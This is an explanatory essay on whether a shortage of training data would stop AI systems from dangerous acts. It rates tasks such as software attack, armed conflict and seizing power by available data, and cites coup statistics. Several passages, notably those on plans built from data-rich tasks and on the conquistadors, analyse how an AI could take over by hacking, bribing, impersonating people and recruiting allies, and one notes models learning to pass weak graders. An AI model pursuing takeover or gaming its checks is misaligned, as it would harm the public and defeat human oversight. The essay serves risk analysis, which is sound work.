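# Would a Shortage of Training Data Hold Back Dangerous AI?

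## The argument from missing data

The argument from missing data is a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, or at least that it will do so soon. Present AI systems learn from examples, usually in enormous numbers. The acts that worry people most, such as inventing a new kind of weapon, outmanoeuvring a government or taking lasting control of a state, have left few examples. There are no records of ten thousand successful seizures of power with every decision written out, and nobody can stage that many for practice. Sceptics conclude that a system that needs examples on that scale should fail at such acts, even if it writes excellent software.

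If the argument holds, it is good news, because a shortage of training data would offer protection that does not depend on anyone's good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The argument from missing data gives a reason to expect that AI systems will continue to lack some of those capabilities.

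### How AI systems learn

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets them during training by adjusting them a little whenever the model guesses wrong, to improve the next guess.

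In the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Over trillions of tokens, it learns grammar, facts and many patterns of reasoning from whatever people happened to write down. According to the argument from missing data, that text may contain too little about dangerous acts.

Developers then turn to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, describes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as a way of manufacturing data. The developer uses computing power to run attempts until some succeed, then trains the model to imitate the successes. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model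 with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand independent attempts. With a one in a million chance, the figure drops to 0.1 per cent, and with no chance, extra attempts don't help. A model can easily make a thousand attempts at a programming exercise, but it can't make a thousand attempts to outwit the same government.

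A model can also learn during use, without any change to its weights. While working on a task, it can read a manual, keep notes, look back at what failed an hour ago and reason about what to do next. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each gets one session and leaves written advice for the next. Patel thinks no amount of written advice would let the last student play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. The equivalent for AI is continual learning, in which the weights keep changing as the system works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a split in 2025 over how soon it would arrive. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw its absence as a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei,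 the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful.

### The premises

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one trainee surgeon is safe after 50 operations and another after 200, the first is four times as sample-efficient at that level. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines a curve for each task, showing the best performance a language model can reach with up to a given number of extra training examples. On many tasks the curve had flattened by 5,000 examples. The model had already learned from text before it saw those examples, and a sample count means little without an account of what the learner knew at the start.

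AI systems seem to use data much less efficiently than people do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the roughly 230 billion words used to train a small model with the 100 million or so that a child encounters by the age of 13, but describes the comparison as only illustrative because children also see, touch and converse. Patel estimates that the gap is close to a millionfold for the leading models.

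A task is data-scarce if there are few usable records of anyone doing it and few easy chances to try it.

1. The most dangerous acts require skill at data-scarce tasks.
2. AI systems need a great deal of data to become skilled at a task.
3. Nothing else makes up for the missing data.
4. So AI systems will fail at the most dangerous acts, or will become capable of them only late.

A data shortage gives lasting protection if the systems simply fail, but if they are only late, the protection ends once somebody has gathered the data. The rarity of dangerous acts is also not enough to establish the first premise. A rare act may consist largely of common ones, such as writing code, moving money and sending persuasive messages, and the shortage doesn't hold back a system that can reach its goal through those.

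Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made an early version of this argument in the GPT-4 era. Lee was addressing takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people or states against their will. Lee argued that the knowledge a would-be ruler needs is scattered among millions of people and organisations, and that some of it is know-how they could not put into words. Synthetic data, which is text a model writes to train other models, would not supply this knowledge, because in most fields it only restates what the first model had already read. A million fast AIs might design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse, and that a superintelligent system could still run tests, as long as they were few and fast enough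 for it to stay ahead of the people opposing it. This is a better way to frame the dispute, because almost nobody thinks the number of tests required is exactly zero or in the billions.

### Too few lessons, or no lessons

The current version of the argument comes from two 2026 essays, which identify different problems. Patel argues that AI systems learn too little from each example.

Part of Patel's evidence is what AI companies buy. They pay experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes for many narrow skills, including converting old documents into tidy Word files, and by Patel's account each skill takes at least hundreds of people. The model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a person might do a textbook problem once or twice. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel took this spending as a sign that the companies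 don't believe they are close to building something that learns as people do. If they were close, there would be little point in training models to use web browsers and Excel beforehand.

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so one might hope that size will close the gap. Patel replies with a scaling law, an equation that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. In the well-known "Chinchilla" version it reads

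L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. The terms for size and for data simply add. Even an infinitely large model therefore gets rid of only the middle term. For a developer who has already divided a computing budget between size and data in the best proportion, the middle term equals β/α times the last one, and removing it lets D shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) with no loss of accuracy. The published constants (α about 0.34, β about 0.28) make that factor roughly 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold saving barely dents a gap of thousands or millions.

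The algebra is sound, but it is about predicting text. In the discussion under Patel's essay, one reader pointed out that people would score terribly on next-token prediction, so it is an odd way to compare them with machines. The equation is also consistent with another reader's point that a small drop in prediction error can come with a large gain in useful skills, perhaps including the ability to learn new things during use.

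Patel also explains why poor sample efficiency has not stopped AI from being useful. A company can spend enormous amounts teaching a model to do accounts because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. That spending makes sense for common work, but not for an act that someone attempts once in a generation. Patel's version of the argument therefore gives some real support to sceptics about catastrophe, though the essay itself is about office work and AI research. The support lasts only as long as AI systems go on learning this inefficiently.

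*The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), by the writer Tom Reed, disputes the expectation that once AI can do AI research, every other ability will soon follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just made a forecast about the research itself in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He gave a chance of 60 per cent or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Reed is willing to suppose that such research will happen, but denies that it would quickly produce superintelligence in every field from inside a data centre. The argument has five steps.

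1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot fix this, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fix it either. Automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand, and some of the data come into being only when real people in a market make choices.
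5. So the data for superintelligence in most fields will come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy.

For the first step, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are and to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if general ability were spreading from one field to the next. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because companies would also pay for targeted practice if general ability were spreading somewhat more slowly than their customers wanted.

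Reed's and Patel's arguments diverge at the third step. An AI system that learned a thousand times more from each example would overcome most of the obstacle Patel describes, but not the one Reed describes, because it would have no examples to learn from. Reed asks how well AI would write software today if the Internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. On Reed's account, most tasks are already in that position, because the writing about them mostly describes the work without recording its steps. "There is no Github for closing a Series B, winning a knife fight," Reed writes, referring to the site where programmers keep their code and its history.

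The title comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated system that improved itself against its own tests would seem to be approaching superintelligence while getting better mainly at the tests. Reed considers the objection that such a system might invent a superb method of continual learning, then learn everything else within moments of leaving the data centre. Reed replies that nobody can tell a superb learning method from a mediocre one without trying it on a wide range of real problems.

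Reed acknowledges that the claim about what data companies hold is partly a guess, and allows for exceptions. One is coding, where AI companies are their own customers. A company could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and fitting the workers with cameras, but this would be slow and expensive. Reed does not conclude that superintelligence is impossible, or that the world will look normal in fifty years. Patel sketched the same route in a 2025 essay on continual learning, which described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" with AIs learning on the job throughout the economy. This is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about catastrophe. The danger would arrive later and more visibly, but it would come from AI's success in ordinary work, which most companies would be very reluctant to slow down.

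### Other readings of the same gap

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it implies about AI safety, agrees that today's systems learn poorly but draws a far more alarming conclusion. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a much better kind of learning algorithm exists and has yet to be found. His proof is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, so it cannot be very complicated, yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors had practised on the savannah. A person given a new kind of remote-controlled robot also gets better at operating it quickly, within a few hours.

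Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could learn everything from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, and that the new approach might go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, with little or no deployment on the way. Reed forecasts the reverse, because the two disagree about what general intelligence is. Reed sees it as a stock of practised skills, while Byrnes sees it as the ability to work out what one does not know. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has never come across cryptocurrency, spends a day reading and playing with the code, and ends up understanding it more deeply than any human expert. This is an easy case, because cryptocurrency comes with documentation and with software that anybody can run, while a struggle inside a ruling party has neither.

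The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. Byrnes's figure for the hardware also rests, as he admits, on a set of opinions about what the brain is computing. A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as an unsolved problem, and if nobody knows how to build the better learner, it may be a long way off.

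One could also argue that most of the gap isn't real, because the usual comparisons unfairly match an experienced person against an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Prior knowledge helps a great deal even in a simple video game. When experimenters disguised the familiar objects in one, the time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Language models have prior knowledge too, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Known methods that use more computing power but less data might close much of any remaining gap. For instance, a system can learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it.

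Patel answers some of this, estimating that even counting the sixteen years, the teenager needs at least a thousand times less data than self-driving car companies have used. Evolution cannot have supplied the difference as stored knowledge, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Patel's best point is that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a model that has already read much of the Internet still seems to need something like that when developers train a new skill into it. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Patel is counting what it takes to change the weights, while defenders of current methods are looking at what a model can do when given a manual. For a dangerous act with no training data, what the model can do with a manual may matter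 more.

A discussion in the comments under *Foom and Doom 1* questioned whether sample efficiency is the right concept at all. Byrnes said that people who think in terms of language models imagine teaching an AI to run a restaurant through a research project that collects emails and files from successful owners or builds a restaurant simulator. No human owner has ever prepared that way, and for many tasks the files do not exist. The other participant expected more capable AIs not to need such projects, but thought they would often find them worthwhile anyway, since many copies can use what is learned once. Byrnes replied that people often do things nobody has done before, and he questioned what sample efficiency could mean when there are no samples. The other participant answered that one can still compare how well a person and an AI learn from the same information, including what they pick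 up on the job, although the comparison is meaningless where people succeed without learning anything new.

This is a problem for Reed's third step. If a lack of examples guaranteed failure, no one would ever have done anything for the first time. Someone planning an unprecedented act still knows a good deal about its parts and learns more during the attempt, so there is usually some relevant data. There may well be too little, but that has to be shown for each task and doesn't follow from the act's novelty alone.

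### When scarcity binds

A shortage of training data holds an AI system back when the system fails at a task because it lacks data and nothing else fills the gap. Showing that data are scarce is not enough to establish this. The plan must also depend on the task, with no way around it through better-documented work, and the system must lack the skill the task requires. The task may require little skill if a failed attempt has no consequences, but a great deal if there is only one chance.

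The shortage must also be the cause of the failure. One test is to imagine giving the same system all the records and practice it could use. If it would still fail for lack of money, factories or human followers, more data would not solve the problem. The opposite mistake is to see a system succeed at a task with plenty of data and assume that it would do as well with little.

What remains is the third premise, that nothing makes up for the missing data. The candidates are these:

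- Transfer, which is skill at one task that comes from training on others. Someone who has negotiated a hundred commercial contracts does not start from nothing at a peace conference.
- Learning during use, through notes, memory and reasoning while the task is under way.
- Well-chosen experiments, where a few informative trials replace a great many careless ones.
- Self-play, in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself.
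- Practice in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real world.
- Help from people who have the know-how, whether or not they understand what they are helping with.
- Experience gained in deployment, which is the only one that Reed thinks will work in most fields.

The argument fails for a given task if any one of these methods works, alone or in combination, so a sceptic has to rule them all out. The last method also makes the answer depend on the date, because Patel expects continual learning to make deployment part of training, with a model that might change every day in response to millions of sessions of work. A check before release would then be weak evidence of what the system could do months later, so Patel suggests that governments wanting to test for dangerous abilities should instead inspect developers every month or quarter.

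## Sorting dangerous tasks by the data they offer

Judging whether something fills the gap in an AI system's training data requires knowing how big the gap is, which varies enormously between tasks. Five questions give a rough idea of its size.

1. Are there records of people doing the task, or only writing about it? A list of every move in a chess game is a record. An essay on how to play endgames is not.
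2. Is the outcome checkable? It is if a person or a program can judge cheaply and reliably whether an attempt succeeded.
3. How long does feedback take? A thousand copies of a system that each get a verdict every minute will complete about 1.4 million attempts a day. If an attempt takes six months and only one can run at a time, a year yields two.
4. What does a failed attempt cost, and can anyone undo it? Anybody can restart a program that crashes, but plotters whose coup fails rarely get a second chance.
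5. Does the task stay the same over time? The rules of chess have barely changed in a century, so old games are still useful. Records of an army's last war may mislead if its opponents have changed their tactics since.

A task doesn't need good answers to all five questions. Plentiful records of a stable task may be enough even if new attempts take many resources. When there are few records, attempts that take few resources and have a checkable outcome may be enough, because the system can produce its own records.

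### Games and commentary

The first question matters most to Reed, who compares training a model on writing about a task to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion, which players discuss at length online, but it isn't great at playing the game. Reed also doesn't believe that a model able to predict every word of a political biography would know how to become president.

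Chess is a good place to test the comparison because it has plenty of both commentary and records of human games. AlphaZero is an awkward example, though, since it learned from neither. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it improved by playing against itself.

*SentiMATE* (Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy, 2019) came close to running Reed's thought experiment. The researchers started with about 300,000 moves that people had commented on in an online forum, and added more from other websites. After discarding comments that didn't judge the move, they had about 15,000 moves, each with a verdict of good or bad that a language program had extracted from the comment. A neural network then learned to predict the verdict from the board before and after the move. It won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. Because it struggled to deliver checkmate, the researchers gave the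 win to whichever side had the better position after 40 moves. The network had learned something from the commentary, but a player that can't reliably beat random moves is very weak. It also had the advantage of seeing the actual positions along with the verdicts, though 15,000 moves is a tiny amount of data.

Game records alone can take a system much further. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network with 210 million weights on 1.07 billion games from the website Lichess, without commentary. The network won a 200-game match against a language model 13 times its size that had learned from a mixture of games, books and forum posts. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the kind of data may not be the only reason it won.

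Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They varied the chess data given to one language model while keeping the amount fixed. Examples that gave only the best move, or the best sequence of moves, produced the best results on tasks such as choosing a move. Prose explanations did worse, and one set, which described a search through possible moves, did harm. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the prose diluted the useful part, the moves and their values. Still, a mixture with a little of every type, including prose, worked better than moves alone. Programs and other models had written the prose, so good human commentary might have done better.

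Much the same happened with a language. Kalamang has so few speakers and so little written material that it hardly appears in training data, but a linguist has published a grammar of it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and tested how well each helped Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash translate from English into Kalamang. They scored how closely the results matched correct translations, with 100 as a perfect match. The model scored 11.0 with no help, 22.6 with the explanations alone, 33.7 with the example sentences and their word-by-word glosses, and 34.4 with the whole book. The explanations were over three times as long as the examples but added only 0.7 points to them. On their own, the explanations still roughly doubled the model's score, and later models may benefit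 more from them.

In medicine, learning from text has produced real skill. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on real cases from a Boston emergency department. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. *Science* published the study in April 2026. According to the medical information service epocrates, in that version the model was right or nearly right in 67.1 per cent of 76 cases at triage, when the least information is available, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for the physicians.

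*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only comparisons of this kind make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf". That is a fair objection to the idea that the model could replace a doctor, and it also helps to explain the result. Diagnosis from written notes is done in text, and medical journals have long published cases that set out the symptoms, tests, reasoning and final diagnosis. These cases are closer to game records than to commentary. Reed makes a similar exception for programming, where the text is the work itself.

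So Reed is right that models learn much more from records than from descriptions, but they do learn something from descriptions, and the gap is smallest for work that people already do in writing. Such work makes up a good part of some dangerous tasks.

### Why a new problem can have plenty of data

A task can lack any record of success and still not be short of training data, as mathematics shows. AI systems had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to copy. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Two months earlier, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88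 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Computers can check every step of a proof written in a language called Lean. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the people who maintain the language certified it the next day. A checker like this also lets a system generate its own training data, because it reliably identifies the successful attempts for the system to learn from. The improved system can then solve some problems that were previously out of reach. The system needs a supply of easier problems, at least some of which it can already solve, but it doesn't need a solution to the hardest one.

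That last condition applies to all reinforcement learning and can be hard to meet. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models on chess puzzles, with a strong chess network scoring every move. The models' accuracy levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent, while players rated 1800 reach about 66 per cent. Giving the models a thousand worked explanations from a better model made no difference. Before the reinforcement learning, none of the models could work out the board position after one to five moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier training data contained very little about chess but a great deal of mathematics.

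A later project got past this obstacle by giving a language model a better start. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a network that already played chess extremely well. In each of seven rounds, the combined system analysed the positions its moves would lead to, a chess engine filtered out mistakes, and the researchers retrained the system on the remaining analysis. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. The leading general-purpose models in the same comparison reached 2071 and 2201. Without the chess network, the system's rating before the seven rounds was 514 instead of 1782.

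Mathematics had both a huge library of proofs of other theorems and a checker that is almost never wrong. An expert also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The problem was new, but there was plenty of data for proving theorems.

Many checks are less trustworthy than this one. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. A model trained against such a grader may learn to pass its checks without writing better code, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A plan to win over a wavering general has no automatic grader, so the only check is how the general responds.

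### Seven dangerous tasks

The table applies the five questions to seven tasks that come up in arguments about AI catastrophe. Each rating is a judgement about a whole task, and parts of a task can differ a lot from the rest.

| Task | Records | Checkable outcome? | Feedback time | Failed attempt | Stability | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software attack | Many | Mostly | Seconds to days | Cheap on a test copy, risky on a live target | Programs change, but similar flaws recur | Rich |
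| AI research | Many, some private | Often, at small scale | Minutes to months | Computing time | Methods change quickly | Mostly rich |
| Mass persuasion | Many messages, fewer measured effects | Partly | Minutes to years | Usually cheap | Audiences adapt | Mixed |
| New biological or physical technology | Much published science, fewer failures | Usually, by physical test | Days to years | Expensive, sometimes dangerous | Natural laws don't change | Mixed |
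| Running an unfamiliar organisation | Few in public | Partly | Weeks to years | Costly, but often reversible | Varies by place and people | Scarce at first |
| Armed conflict | Many of single engagements, few of whole wars | Partly | Seconds to years | Lives, with no way back | Opponents adapt | Scarce above the level of a single engagement |
| Seizing power | Few, with little on the decisions | Only afterwards | Hours to years | Usually final | Every state is different | Scarce |

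Software attack has the best evidence behind its rating. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence. The tests it covers give an idea of how many records exist. One contains 1,507 flaws found in real software, another contains 898, and a third contains 405 blockchain programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Grading is largely automatic. In the first test, for example, an attempt counts only if it crashes the flawed version of a program and leaves the repaired version running.

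Epoch AI distinguished between finding a software flaw and developing an exploit, which uses a known flaw to make the software misbehave. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at developing exploits (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited, and raised four false alarms. False alarms were fairly rare elsewhere, partly because a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real, much as a proof checker confirms that a mathematical proof is valid.

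Breaking into an organisation that is defending itself is harder to practise, because live defenders notice failed attempts and respond, so an attacker can't try again a thousand times. This part of theLLM-assisted task is therefore short of data, even though the task as a whole has more data than any other in the table. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute, a British government body, could not determine whether the model was a serious threat to well-defended systems.

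AI research gets a similar rating because its raw material is code and a small experiment can return a score within minutes. Badanin designed the chess network partly by automated search. A program trained each configuration for a fixed time and scored it on the same data, and the results determined what to try next. The largest training runs don't work like this, since even a rich company can afford only a few. Feedback is also slower for the skill of deciding which experiments to spend computing power on.

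There is much more data on persuading people in a single conversation than on persuading a whole society. Speeches, advertisements and arguments are abundant, and a trial with volunteers can measure a change of opinion immediately. It is much harder to tell whether a campaign swung an election, because there is no second electorate that never saw the campaign.

For new technology, the usual problem is that testing is slow and expensive. Old measurements stay useful because the laws of nature don't change, and tests show clearly whether a prototype works, but someone has to build the prototype first. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Reed accepts that current AI could help people design drones faster, but doubts that even a much later model could produce a superior drone by itself, without advice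 from the front or a chance to learn from failed prototypes. The mixed rating covers a wide range, from a small change to a familiar design, for which the literature may be nearly enough, to a device that works on an untried principle.

Managers' daily work is mostly in private email, in meetings and in people's heads. Profits are easy to measure, but a good year may be due more to the market than to the person in charge. The rating is only "scarce at first" because most organisations can survive a few bad decisions, which gives a newcomer time to learn.

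Armed conflict produces much more data on individual actions than on whole wars. Drone flights and artillery strikes happen by the thousand and are often filmed. Armies hold most of those records, and Reed thinks Ukraine is already using its data as leverage. Whole wars are rare and last for years, nobody can rerun one with a different plan, and the enemy tries to make lessons from the last one useless.

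Seizing power does badly on every question. Scholars have catalogued past coups, but their catalogues don't record what the plotters promised each officer or why one of the officers changed sides. A coup may look certain to succeed for a week and then fail. There are no past cases of takeover by an AI system, and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard against the next.

### Plans built from data-rich tasks

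The tasks rated as short of data are no barrier if a plan can avoid them. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that an AI system has a 95 per cent chance at each of nine steps but only a 5 per cent chance at the tenth, for which it lacks data. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 3 per cent chance of success. If the system can replace the tenth step with two data-rich ones, at 95 per cent each, the chance rises to 57 per cent. The risk therefore depends on how hard it is to get round the scarcest step, and the average rating of the steps is a poor guide to that.

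Skill at one task can also help a system with another. A system that is good at attacking software might steal the private records it needs to learn a data-scarce task, or steal money and pay people who already know how to do that task. So a rating that is correct for a system working alone with public data could be wrong for one that has broken into a few companies.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that an AI system could be dangerous without any spectacular new science. The essay rules out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and any power of manipulation beyond that of the best human con artist. It argues that speed, memory and better strategic planning would be enough, and that the system would probably begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people. Most of those activities leave plenty of data. But the essay also defines the system as having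 a far more accurate model of the world than any human, at least for competition over resources, and a sceptic says it could not acquire such a model without data. The essay makes a good case that a dangerous plan can skip the invention of new technology, but it assumes the system can choose the steps, time them and recover when an opponent does something unexpected.

Combining the parts of a takeover plan is a separate task, and it belongs near the bottom of the table even if the parts are familiar. An attack that only has to cause damage needs much less planning of this kind, because it can be over before anybody responds and the attacker doesn't have to govern anyone afterwards. A shortage of data is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI system could take lasting control of a country than to doubt that it could do the country serious harm.

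## What people achieve on a first attempt

Whether a lack of data would stop AI systems from seizing power depends on how good at it they would need to be. The standard is lower than for ordinary software. A company would not keep an accounting program that got half its invoices wrong, but about half of all coups fail and coups have still removed more than 200 leaders since 1950. An AI system would be dangerous if it were about as reliable as the people who have seized power or done great harm, many of whom had little chance to practise. Mistakes in everyday work are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

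### Coups, uprisings and start-ups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, checked 14 earlier lists of coups against news reports and other records. They counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the armed forces or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 lasted three days, so theirs counts as a failure. The success rate ranged from 33 per cent in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56 per cent in Asia.

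The overall success rate has hardly changed since. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses a later version of the same data, lists 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes between 1950 and 2024. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported that coups succeeded in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed in Benin within eight weeks in late 2025, but three cases are too few to show a change. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would substantially revise their data, so the exact figures may change.

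The success rate also depends on when an attempt is counted as beginning. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. People who have only begun to plan a coup therefore have a lower than one in two chance of success, but nobody knows how much lower.

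Uprisings from outside the state, especially armed ones, succeed less often than coups. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, examined 565 campaigns that had begun and ended since 1900 and that aimed to remove a national leadership or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. Since 2010 the rates have been under 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and under 8 per cent for violent ones.

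The decline seems to have continued. According to a press report quoted in Chief Organizer's *Protests Aren't Movements* (2022), which gives figures from the same Harvard project, two in three protest movements demanding systemic change succeeded in the early 2000s, one in three by the end of the 2010s, and perhaps one in six in the early 2020s. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, have been defeated since 2010. Chenoweth thinks governments may have learned to handle protest better, but gives more weight to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Even with an excellent plan for an uprising, an AI system would still need people to take part.

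None of these political statistics separates beginners from people who had tried before. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) makes that distinction for 8,753 founders of companies that had raised venture capital. It counts a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year and other differences, it estimates a 20.9 per cent chance of success for first-time founders, 21.8 per cent for founders whose previous company had failed, and 30.3 per cent for those whose previous company had succeeded.

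Founders who had failed once did not do clearly better than beginners, so experience alone probably doesn't explain why founders who had succeeded once did better. Gompers and colleagues conclude that skill matters more, including skill at timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 per cent eventually went public, compared with 18 per cent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good year and industry once tended to do so again. Reputation may also help, because engineers and customers are more willing to back somebody who has succeeded before. Experience seemed to help a little when the researchers compared companies instead of individual founders, since companies with a founder who had tried before, even unsuccessfully, succeeded about four percentage points more often. But one earlier company isn't much practice, and investors had already picked out everyone in the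 study as promising.

### The conquistadors

Coup plotters and founders usually know the place they are operating in, but some conquerors did not. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the research group AI Impacts, describes three such conquests from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three began with very small forces. Cortés had six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*.

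Kokotajlo argued that an AI system starting out in a laboratory would not necessarily need godlike technology to take over, contrary to the view that it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquerors' weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, despite knowing the country much better, and thinks they would have lacked the conquerors' skill at strategy and diplomacy.

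In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a way of gathering allies. The invader wins a small fight or makes a good offer, some of the local people join, and the larger army can then take on a stronger opponent. By the time Cortés was fighting for the Aztec capital, 98 per cent of his army were native allies. On this account, an AI system would need enough of an advantage to win the early fights and a reason for people to join it, but it wouldn't need to be stronger than everyone at once.

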